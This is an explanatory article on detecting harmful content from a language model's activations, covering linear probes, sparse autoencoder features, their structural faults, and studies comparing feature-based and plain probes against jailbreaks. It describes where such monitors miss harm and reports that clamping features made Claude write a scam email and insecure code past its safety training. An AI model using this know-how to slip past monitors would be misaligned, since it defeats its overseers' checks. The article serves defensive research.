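# Detecting Harmful Content from a Language Model's Internal Features and Attribution Graphs

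## What a monitor can read while a model answers

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Several large developers therefore also run monitors, separate checks that look for harmful requests or answers and can stop them.

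Many monitors read text, but a monitor can also read the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a question and generates each word of its answer. This usually involves fitting a small classifier to these numbers. Two more elaborate tools are meant to make the numbers intelligible first. A sparse autoencoder splits them into features that people can label, and an attribution graph traces an output back through such features.

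### One question, step by step

When a user asks "Which household chemicals are dangerous to mix?", a tokenizer first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model looks up a long list of numbers called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers.

Nearly all current LLMs are transformers, and a standard transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the position holding "mix" can take in something from "household chemicals". The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the information at each position separately. Neither part overwrites what it receives. Each adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, from which all later layers read. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update for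 layer ℓ in two lines, leaving out some rescaling:

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. It equals the vector the model first looked up plus everything the layers through ℓ have added. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. A nine-token question in a 30-layer model yields 270 activations in the residual stream alone, and a monitor can also read the separate outputs of the attention and MLP parts.

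After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software uses these probabilities to pick the first token of the answer.

Everything up to this point is prefill, the phase in which the model processes all the existing text in parallel. That text includes the question, any earlier conversation and any instructions from the company running the service. The model also stores intermediate results for each token in the key-value cache so it doesn't have to compute them again. The next phase is decode. Each new token is added to the text and passes through all the layers, where attention uses the cached results for earlier tokens, and the model then produces the next token. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes this loop as running until a stopping criterion is met, such as a token that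 marks the end. An answer of 300 tokens takes about 300 rounds, and each round produces a new set of activations.

Attention in these models covers only the current token and earlier ones, so a token's activation doesn't depend on anything that comes later. The model therefore computes the activation in the same way whether it is reading the token or has just written it. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) relies on this property. A developer can run thousands of finished conversations through prefill, train a monitor on the resulting activations, and then use that monitor during decode. The finished conversations need to resemble what the model itself writes.

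### Request, answer, refusal, topic

Suppose a novelist plotting a murder, a parent clearing out the cupboard under the sink, and someone who plans to poison a neighbour all ask a model about household chemicals. If they type the same words after the same conversation, the model computes the same activations for all three, apart from rounding errors. A monitor therefore can't tell from those activations which of them intends to poison someone.

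Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave, discusses a nearly identical case. It supposes that 1,000 users send the question, most of them curious or careful, and concludes that telling them what to keep apart is probably fine. A request for detailed instructions for making a dangerous gas at home calls for more hesitation, even though the facts overlap. Wording and stated purpose can therefore change the right response, even though the model cannot verify the purpose. A "harmful request" label reflects a policy about what people may ask for in a given context, and it can apply to a message whose sender is innocent.

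The meaning of "malicious" varies between datasets. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts from four public collections. In one, "malicious" means that the prompt asks for something harmful. In two others, it means a prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. Two monitors trained to detect "malicious prompts" could therefore detect quite different things.

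Detecting a harmful answer is a different task from detecting a harmful request, because models can answer the same harmful request differently. When asked for the gas-making instructions, one model may decline and offer safety advice while another starts listing steps. Mishra and colleagues therefore assign their answer label to each pair of prompt and model, and mark it harmful if the answer complies with a malicious intent. Other developers label the request and answer together, since an answer can look innocent without the request.

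A model's tendency to refuse is an unreliable sign of harm, even though safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests. A model can refuse a harmless request, such as the worried parent's, and a successful jailbreak suppresses the refusal while leaving the request as harmful as before. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue for treating harmfulness and refusal as distinct directions in a model's activations. A monitor that had learned to detect upcoming refusals instead of harm would tend to miss jailbreaks, which are the cases where a second check is most useful.

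Topic is the easiest of the four to confuse with harm. The novelist, the parent and the poisoner all ask about toxic chemicals. A monitor trained to distinguish questions about poisons from questions about cake recipes can get a perfect score by detecting chemistry, but it will then flag every toxicologist who uses the service. The usual remedy is to include harmless examples that look harmful, often called "hard negatives". Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) face a difficult version of the problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, because requests to attack a system closely resemble the much more common requests to defend one. Wu and Wei (2026) go further in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* and build matched pairs. For example, a request about printing passable twenty-pound notes at home is paired with a harmless one about printing passable stage money, with nearly every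 other word unchanged, so a monitor that only detects the subject of home printing cannot tell them apart.

The operator of a service may also care about topic, even when the content isn't harmful in the sense above. Mallagundla and Patel's monitor labels each token with one of seven business topics, such as legal or customer service, so that a company could notice when its billing assistant starts giving legal advice.

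### The alternative: guard models that read text

A guard model, such as Llama Guard, ShieldGemma or WildGuard, is a separate language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guards that classify a prompt or an answer as safe, unsafe or "controversial", which means that its harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. For answers, these guards also report whether the model refused, which distinguishes two of the targets above. The models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* instead reason about whether the text breaks a written policy, which the developer supplies with the text and can change by editing the document.

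Guards also differ in when they act. A guard that checks only the prompt can stop a request before the model writes anything, but it has to predict how the model would respond. Checking the finished answer avoids this prediction, but the model has to generate the whole answer first, and the user either waits for the check or sees the answer before it is checked.

Streaming guards check an answer while the model is writing it. *FreoStream* (2026) gives the general form, in which the guard takes the user's request, the answer so far and the newest token at each decoding step, and returns a judgement (safe or unsafe) and an action (continue or block). The guard can't see later tokens, and an unfinished sentence can be ambiguous. *SentGuard* (2026) therefore waits for complete sentences and checks them while the model continues writing. Its stated reasons are that token-by-token judgements are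 unstable and require too many calls to the guard.

All these systems work with any model, including one that the developer can reach only through an API (a connection that sends text in and gets text back). But they add cost, because a second model has to process everything the first one reads and writes. Kramár and colleagues point out that this could double the total cost if the second model is about as capable as the first.

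### What internal access adds, and what it takes

A monitor on activations avoids most of that extra computation because the model must compute its activations anyway to answer. The monitor copies some of them and does a little arithmetic. The simplest probe that Wu and Wei fit to Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, has 3,584 weights, one for each number in a single activation. That is roughly one weight for every two million model parameters. Copying also takes time, and the total time grows with the number of layers and tokens the monitor reads, but the monitor doesn't need a second language model.

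Reading activations may also let a monitor detect harmful content earlier. The activations for the user's question are available at the end of prefill, before the first word of the answer, and the model computes new ones with every token after that. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), a software library for running such monitors, distinguishes probes that sit on the generation path and can halt an answer from probes that run alongside without slowing it. On servers that process many requests in one batch, an extra token or two may get through before the answer halts.

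Activations may hold information that is hard to get from the text, though I would not call it "hidden". For example, if a user disguises a request in a cipher, the model has to work out what the request means to answer it. Its activations may then contain that meaning even if a small guard model cannot decode the message.

The text and the model's weights fully determine the activations, so a capable enough reader with both could work out everything the activations contain. A monitor that reads the activations can skip that work because the model has already computed them.

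All of this requires access to the activations, which API customers do not have. The company that serves a model can monitor its activations, and so can anyone running a model with downloadable weights, but even they have some engineering to do. For example, the standard package of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, offers no way to read important internal states, which is why the plug-in *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) was created.

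Khatri explains why adding a monitor is fiddly. To save time, a server runs many users' requests through the model together. Each layer's activations form one table in which some rows come from one user's prompt and others from the newest token of another user's answer, and the arrangement changes at every step. The monitor has to work out which rows belong to which user. It also has to read the residual stream, but in vLLM's version of the Llama models, the obvious place to tap a layer gives the MLP's output instead.

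A probe works only for the model whose activations it was trained on. Wu and Wei note that each new model therefore needs a new probe, whereas the same guard model can work with the next release.

### The linear probe and its mistakes

The standard monitor of this kind is the linear probe, a classifier with a one-line formula:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is an activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. It turns a sum of 0 into 0.5, a sum of 2 into about 0.88, and a sum of −3 into about 0.05. Geometrically, w defines a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far h lies along it.

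To train the probe, a developer runs labelled examples through the model, saves the activations, and adjusts w and b until harmful examples score high and harmless ones score low. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is −log p for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, so confident mistakes produce the largest loss. Training the probe does not change the language model. An SAE probe has the same form but uses feature values from a sparse autoencoder in place of h.

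The formula doesn't specify which activations to use. Wu and Wei's simplest probe reads one layer at the last token of the prompt. Kramár and colleagues' basic linear probe averages the scores of all tokens in the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula at every token of an exchange, sometimes joining the activations of several layers into one long vector. Its labels describe whole exchanges, so even the harmless opening words of a harmful exchange are labeled "harmful".

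A probe outputs a score, and somebody has to choose a threshold above which the monitor acts. A harmful item that scores above the threshold is a true positive, and a harmless one is a false positive, or false alarm. A harmful item that scores below the threshold is a false negative, or miss. The true positive rate is the share of harmful items the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags.

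Suppose a monitor scores three harmful requests at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three harmless ones at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.55, it catches two harmful requests and raises no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches all three but also flags one harmless request.

For a single number that does not depend on the threshold, researchers often use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area equals the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, the harmful item scores higher in eight of the nine such pairs (the exception is 0.3 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

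AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that no public service could use because they would block too many ordinary users. Companies running a monitor on live traffic often report the flag rate instead, which is the share of all traffic that the monitor flags. They can measure it without knowing which flagged items were harmful. When harmful traffic is very rare, the flag rate is close to the false positive rate, but it does not show how many harmful exchanges the monitor missed.

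## How a sparse autoencoder turns activations into features

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, finds thousands of directions in a model's activations without using labels, whereas a linear probe finds one direction for a label chosen in advance. People then try to work out what each of the SAE's directions responds to. If one responds to instructions for making poison, a monitor could track it, and anyone reviewing the monitor's alarms would have some idea of what triggered them.

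### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is one of the numbers that an MLP computes between its input and its output. Some neurons track one recognisable thing, but many don't, which makes them hard to interpret individually. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 explain all 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. Its short explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 neurons, under 2% of the total.

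The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) set out and tested on very small networks. On this view, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space with 3,584 dimensions can hold only 3,584 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction.

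When concepts have overlapping directions, activating one makes others look slightly active too, which is called interference. Interference does little harm if concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, because two overlapping concepts are then rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five concepts into two numbers and then recover them. When the concepts were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the concepts were rarely active, it also stored others, in overlapping directions. If five directions are evenly spaced around a plane, activating one at strength 1 produces a reading of 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. A small negative bias followed by a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero, removes all four false readings.

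Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Superposition is not the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues consider one on/off neuron and four equally likely concepts, each of which predicts a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one concept and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training would therefore favour a neuron that fires for two concepts, even with no overlapping directions. Whatever the cause, the useful units are probably directions that mix many neurons, so we need a method for finding them.

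### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE is a small network with two steps:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder takes an activation h and produces f, a list of feature values that is much longer than h. Each row of W_enc acts like a little linear probe for one feature, and σ is a rule that sets most of the results to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the few values that remain. Each column of W_dec is the direction dᵢ of one feature, so the reconstruction ĥ is a weighted sum of directions:

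ĥ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Researchers call the full set of M directions a dictionary. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides dictionaries for the open model Qwen3-8B that turn 4,096 activation values into about 64,000 feature values. At most 50 or 100 of these feature values are nonzero for any one token, depending on the version.

To train an SAE, a developer collects activations from a large amount of text (Bricken and colleagues used eight billion) and adjusts the SAE's weights to reduce a loss of this general form:

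loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty S for using too many features, weighted by λ. Without some limit on the number of active features, the problem would have no useful answer, because infinitely many combinations of the 64,000 directions add up to the same 4,096 numbers. The penalty favors combinations of few features, on the assumption that the model's own concepts are also sparse. The loss does not measure whether features are meaningful, and Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that reconstruction and sparsity are only a proxy for the interpretable features they want.

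SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. Early SAEs used a ReLU for σ and an L1 penalty, which adds up the feature values. This is easy to train, but the penalty grows with the strength of each active feature as well as the number of them, so the SAE underestimates feature values, an error called shrinkage. For example, if the right value for a feature is 2 and λ is 1, the SAE minimises (2 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = 1.5.

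A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, so it avoids shrinkage, but it allows the same number of features for every token, whether the token is a comma or a word with a complex meaning.

A JumpReLU SAE gives each feature its own threshold θ. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass through unchanged, so the number of active features can vary from token to token. The L0 penalty is the number of active features. This number is hard to train on because it stays constant as a threshold moves, then jumps when the threshold crosses a value. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) solves this by estimating the effect of moving a threshold from the values close to it. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, its SAEs reconstructed activations at least as faithfully as TopK SAEs at equal sparsity, and human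 and automated raters found the two kinds of features about equally interpretable.

### A case small enough to do by hand

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, and the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, with no biases and a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 for each feature. The activation is (2, 0.3).

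The encoder multiplies the activation by each direction:

- feature 1: 2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 2
- feature 2: 2 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3
- feature 3: 2 × (−0.6) + 0.3 × (−0.8) = −1.44

Only feature 1 exceeds 0.5, so the feature values are (2, 0, 0) and the decoder returns (2, 0), losing the 0.3. Keeping feature 2 would reduce the squared error by 0.09 but add λ to the penalty, so dropping it gives a lower loss whenever λ is above 0.09.

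Now suppose that feature 2 stands for a request for something dangerous, and that the signal is weak because the user has wrapped the request in a story. A harmless story with the activation (2, 0) would give the same feature values, so no classifier that reads only those values can tell the two apart. A raw-activation probe with weights (0, 1) would still output 0.3 for the dangerous request and 0 for the harmless story. Whether 0.3 is enough to act on depends on how much harmless activations vary in that direction, and much of what a threshold removes is interference. But the lost part makes up only about 2% of the activation's squared length, so an SAE can score 98% on reconstruction here and still lose the signal the monitor needed.

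The same dictionary shows why sparsity matters. If feature 3 alone is active at strength 1, the activation is (−0.6, −0.8) and the encoder recovers it perfectly. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, the activation is (0.4, −0.8), and the three results are 0.4, −0.8 and 0.4. None of them reaches the threshold, so the reconstruction is (0, 0). Such a complete loss should be unusual in practice, because directions in thousands of dimensions overlap far less than three directions in a plane, and a trained encoder can partly compensate for the overlap.

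### How a feature gets its label

Training produces numbered features without names. To work out what a feature represents, researchers usually start by running a large amount of text through the model and the SAE and reading the passages where the feature is most active. Templeton and colleagues did this for feature 31,164,353 of their largest SAE for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and nearly all the strongest examples mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge.

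Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so developers give a language model examples of text that activate a feature and ask it to describe what they have in common. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, also test the descriptions. They give a model some passages that activate a feature and some that don't, and it writes a description. They then give a model that description with a shuffled set of passages, and it has to pick out the ones that activate the feature. If it picks badly, the description is vague or wrong.

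Researchers can also label a feature by its effect on the model's output. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that compare a feature's direction with the vectors the model uses to choose its next token, which gives a list of words the feature makes more likely. A developer who already has a concept in mind can instead collect texts with and without the concept and find the features whose average values differ most.

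Steering tests change a feature while the model is running. The simplest adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation, h′ = h + αd. Templeton and colleagues instead "clamp" the feature to a chosen value and leave unchanged the part of the activation that their SAE fails to reconstruct. With the bridge feature clamped at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. In a more practical example from *Qwen-Scope*, a Qwen3 model drifted into Chinese while answering an English prompt. Suppressing a highly active feature for Chinese text removed the Chinese and kept the English answer.

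Steering shows that a feature affects what the model writes, which top examples alone can't establish. But a monitor can use a feature that has no effect on the output, provided the feature is active when harmful content is present and inactive otherwise. Top examples test only part of this condition, because they show what the text contains when the feature is strongly active. They don't show how often the monitor would miss harmful content because the feature stays at zero.

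Templeton and colleagues checked the first part by having Claude 3 Opus rate roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features, all chosen for their straightforward meanings. Strong activations matched the labels very well. Weaker ones matched less closely, and the bridge feature also responded faintly to other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers reported trouble finding a rigorous, scalable measure of the second part, which they call sensitivity, though the bridge feature passed a basic check on descriptions of the bridge in several languages. Later experiments have used stricter tests of labels.

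### The safety features in Claude 3 Sonnet

When Templeton and colleagues published their work in May 2024, it was an open question whether SAEs would work on a large production model. Anthropic trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The team took a random sample of features from the smallest SAE and searched earlier layers for single neurons with similar activations. For 82% of the features, the most correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so most of these features weren't already visible in single neurons.

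Some of the features looked relevant to safety, including ones for security holes in code, hidden backdoors, scam emails, secrecy, flattery and the development of biological weapons. Several passed steering tests. Clamping the scam feature could make the model write a scam email that its safety training would normally have prevented, and clamping the feature for insecure code led it to write a buffer overflow, a type of security bug. When the model declined to explain how to make methamphetamine, the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" was a general harm feature, active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse.

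Templeton and colleagues warned against concluding from such features that a harm detector was nearly finished. They wrote that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety", only that many seem plausibly useful. The existence of these features didn't surprise them, since the huge range of human writing used to train a model includes plenty about crime and betrayal. Knowing about lies, being able to lie, and lying are different things, and they thought it more useful to ask when the features become active.

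The published passages that most activated the bioweapons feature include general discussion of why biological agents are hard to detect and which ones could serve as weapons. A biosecurity briefing would contain similar discussion, so on this evidence the feature tracks a topic rather than harm, which is a drawback for a monitor. The passages also came from web pages and other documents, with no conversations in the format that Claude uses, so they are weak evidence of how often the feature is active in ordinary chats.

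### Which dictionaries are available

Anthropic did not release those dictionaries, but several groups have since published large sets of SAEs for open models. Each SAE is trained on activations from one location in one model, so a full set contains many SAEs.

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind released the first Gemma Scope, which covered every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and some layers of the 27B version. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. Each layer has separate JumpReLU SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, with about 16,000 or 256,000 features. Four layers in each model have a wider choice of SAEs, including residual-stream SAEs with about a million features. Gemma Scope 2 also includes transcoders, which are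 related tools that imitate what an MLP computes and are used in attribution graphs.

McDougall and colleagues provide SAEs for both the base models, which have only learned to continue text, and the instruction-tuned models, which chat with users. They made the second set by training the base models' SAEs further on user prompts and Gemma's answers. This second set is more relevant to a monitor. Mallagundla and Patel built their topic monitor on the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for the last ten layers of the 1B and 4B models, keeping 150 features per layer.

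*Qwen-Scope* covers all layers of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, from 1.7 billion to 35 billion parameters. It uses TopK SAEs on the residual stream, with about 32,000 to 128,000 features. The SAEs for Qwen3.5-27B were trained on an instruction-tuned model and the rest on base models, so using the rest to monitor chat versions requires first checking that the features carry over. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains SAEs on the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. These cover every layer of the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models but only the early residual-stream layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. The weights had not yet been released when the paper appeared in June 2026.

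### Four structural faults

**Reconstruction error** is the part of an activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, h − ĥ. In the toy case it was (0, 0.3). In Claude 3 Sonnet, the three dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the error accounts for up to 35%. Researchers also measure how much worse the model predicts text when they replace its activations with the reconstructions. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that residual-stream SAEs preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did much worse over the next few, and then gradually improved in later layers.

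**Feature splitting** occurs when one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. A single "San Francisco" feature in the 1-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet became two features at 4 million and eleven at 34 million. After such a split, the feature with the most fitting label may cover only a fraction of the concept, so a monitor that uses that feature alone, rather than all eleven, can miss the rest.

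**Feature absorption** occurs when a general feature stays at zero on some examples it should cover because a more specific feature carries the same information there. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a feature in a Gemma Scope dictionary that appeared to represent "starts with S". It was active on most tokens beginning with S, but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction included part of the "starts with S" direction. After the researchers removed that part, the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

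The loss encourages absorption. If the general direction is p and the specific one is c, the activation for "short" is p + c. Separate features for p and c would both have to fire to reconstruct it. If the specific feature's direction is p + c instead, that feature alone reconstructs the activation equally well, with a smaller sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss whenever one concept always implies another, and they found it in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested. Changing the dictionary's size or sparsity didn't eliminate it.

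Of the four faults, this one seems the most troubling for a monitor. Splitting tends to leave visible pieces, whereas an absorbed feature can look perfect in its top examples and still have holes in odd places. A feature for toxic gases might stay at zero for a particularly well-known gas, precisely because that gas has a feature of its own. (That example is hypothetical, but it has the same structure as "short".)

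According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, "Matryoshka" training helped resolve flaws in the newer dictionaries. This method trains the SAE to reconstruct activations from the first part of its dictionary alone as well as from the whole, which encourages the first part to keep general concepts. McDougall and colleagues still list whether this resolves splitting as an open problem. *Tree SAE* (2026), which is designed to learn general and specific features as an explicit hierarchy, measures absorption and splitting with the first-letter tasks that Chanin and colleagues introduced, so much of what researchers know about these faults still comes from spelling tasks.

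**Missing concepts** are concepts the model has learned but that have no feature of their own in the dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Whether a concept gets a feature depends heavily on how often it appears in the training data. They estimate that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion working features. Their largest had about 12 million, because roughly 65% of its 34 million features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

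Information about a concept can be present even when the concept has no feature of its own. Features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, and a classifier that reads many features could use such combinations. A monitor that looks for a single feature named for the concept could not. The concepts it would most need to find, such as an obscure precursor to a chemical weapon, are likely to be rare in ordinary text and so may not have their own features.

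## Harm classifiers built on features, compared with plain probes

A single feature rarely makes a good monitor, even if its label fits, because it may stay at zero on some harmful prompts and respond to harmless ones on the same topic. Developers therefore usually train a small classifier on many features, using labelled examples to set the weight of each one. This classifier is called an SAE probe, and the obvious alternative is a plain linear probe. In comparisons since 2024, the plain probe has usually matched or beaten the SAE probe, and most of the exceptions depend on which plain probe the researchers chose.

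### From labelled prompts to a score

A developer builds an SAE probe in five steps:

1. Collect prompts and label each one harmful or harmless.
2. Run them through the model, save the activations at one layer, and encode each activation with the SAE.
3. Pool the feature values over tokens, so that every prompt has one list of values whatever its length.
4. Select the features whose values differ most between harmful and harmless prompts.
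5. Fit a logistic regression, which has the same one-line formula as the linear probe, to the selected features.

The choice of pooling method can change a classifier's input. Suppose a prompt has three tokens, on which feature A takes the values 0, 4 and 0 and feature B takes the values 1, 0 and 0. Last-token pooling takes the final values, (0, 0), and relies on the model having already moved the relevant information to the end of the prompt. Max-pooling takes each feature's highest value, (4, 1), so it captures every feature that was active anywhere in the prompt. Some researchers instead add up each feature's values and record only whether the total exceeds 1, which here gives (1, 0).

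Max-pooling suits features because each one is supposed to track a concept of its own. It doesn't suit raw activations. If two tokens have the activations (1, −1) and (−1, 1), taking the maximum in each position gives (1, 1), which is neither token's activation. A probe with weights (1, −1) scores the first token at 2 and the pooled vector at 0, so the pooling has erased the very thing the probe was looking for. An attention probe is a better way to let a plain probe read the whole prompt. It learns two directions, q and v:

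score = Σₜ aₜ (v·hₜ), where aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·hₛ)

The direction v scores each token's activation hₜ, as in a linear probe, while q sets the share aₜ that each token contributes to the final score.

For the selection step, the usual measure is the gap between two averages:

sᵢ = |mean of feature i on harmful prompts − mean of feature i on harmless prompts|

The developer keeps the k features with the largest gaps. A k of 16 leaves a list that a person can read, and larger values, up to about 1,000, tend to be more accurate. The regression then minimises

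loss = cross-entropy + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

The L1 penalty is used again here, on the classifier's weights, and makes many of them exactly zero. Plain probes usually penalise the squares of the weights instead, which keeps all the weights small without setting any to zero.

The finished monitor can run with little added compute. A JumpReLU encoder computes each feature separately, so a 16-feature probe takes roughly 16 times the arithmetic of a plain linear probe, which is still tiny compared with the language model's own. Training the SAE beforehand takes most of the added compute.

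### Why a few features might generalise better

An SAE probe never has more information than a plain probe, because the encoder discards part of each activation. Any advantage the SAE probe has must come from making the right pattern easier to learn.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, explained in a progress update on LessWrong why they hoped classifiers built on features would work better than plain probes on prompts from outside the training data. A plain probe has thousands of adjustable weights, so it can learn spurious correlations, which are patterns that go with the label only in the training data, as well as the true signal. The team expected harmful intent to be a fairly simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity, each with its own feature or small cluster of features. A classifier restricted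 to those features would be less able to learn spurious correlations.

There is also a mathematical argument for using features instead of linear probes. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that a linear probe may not reliably read a concept even if the model stores it as a direction, because other concepts overlap with it. In their example, a model has a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once. Known results suggest that a suitable nonlinear method could recover the active ones from about 920 dimensions, while a linear method would need about 20,000. A typical model has around 4,000. An SAE's encoder is nonlinear because it uses thresholds, so it could in principle recover concepts that a linear probe cannot separate. However, these figures are for recovering all the concepts, and a monitor may need only one.

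### Anthropic's bioweapons classifier

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues published *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, an early test of classifiers meant to separate harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons. They asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's preliminary findings at a lab meeting. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other synthetic sets and one set written by people. They used two language models, a small 18-layer transformer and Claude 3 Sonnet, each with its own feature dictionary. Sonnet's dictionary had a million features. The training data for both dictionaries included extra biology text.

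With max-pooling, the features did about as well as raw activations on the synthetic prompts, or slightly better. The gap was clearest on prompts the team had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, which writes data as letters and digits. On these, the SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.96 and the plain probe 0.90. In one of the team's examples, a user asks about the long-term complications of pneumonia. Rewriting the question in text-message spelling changed the plain probe's classification, but the SAE probe still correctly classified it as harmless.

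The ranking changed on the human-written prompts, where last-token pooling beat max-pooling and, in Sonnet, raw activations slightly outperformed features. Max-pooling gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt, and the team suspected that this let it overfit to the synthetic data. The human-written prompts were arguably the most important test for a monitor, because real users also write their own prompts.

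Bricken and colleagues then trained a classifier on the reconstruction error alone. It did about as well as the classifiers built on features or on the full activations. They didn't pursue this, but they suggest that shrinkage may be responsible, since it leaves a little of every feature in the error. Where features did worse than raw activations, adding the error to them closed the gap.

Bricken and colleagues also tried decision trees, which classify a prompt through a short series of yes-or-no questions about features. A person can follow every step of a small tree, but the trees were less accurate than the regressions. The researchers concluded that raw activations were a strong baseline and might be preferable where accuracy matters more than the benefits of features.

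### DeepMind's test with new jailbreaks

To test the promised advantage, the DeepMind team trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on unfamiliar datasets and unfamiliar jailbreaks. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The 3,850 out-of-distribution test examples came from another set of harmful requests, an internal chat dataset, and a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse because they sound toxic.

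Smith and colleagues made both the training and test sets harder. They added jailbreak text to harmful requests, using four jailbreaks for training and two others for the test. They also turned some harmful requests into harmless tasks by keeping the text unchanged and asking the model to do something trivial with it, such as counting the words in training or capitalizing them in the test. A probe that only detected alarming words would wrongly classify these tasks as harmful.

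The plain linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks, and the best single SAE feature did worse. Probes with five or more SAE features closed most of the gap. They were almost perfect on familiar data but lost accuracy on unfamiliar data, although the team had predicted that they would generalise better than the plain probe.

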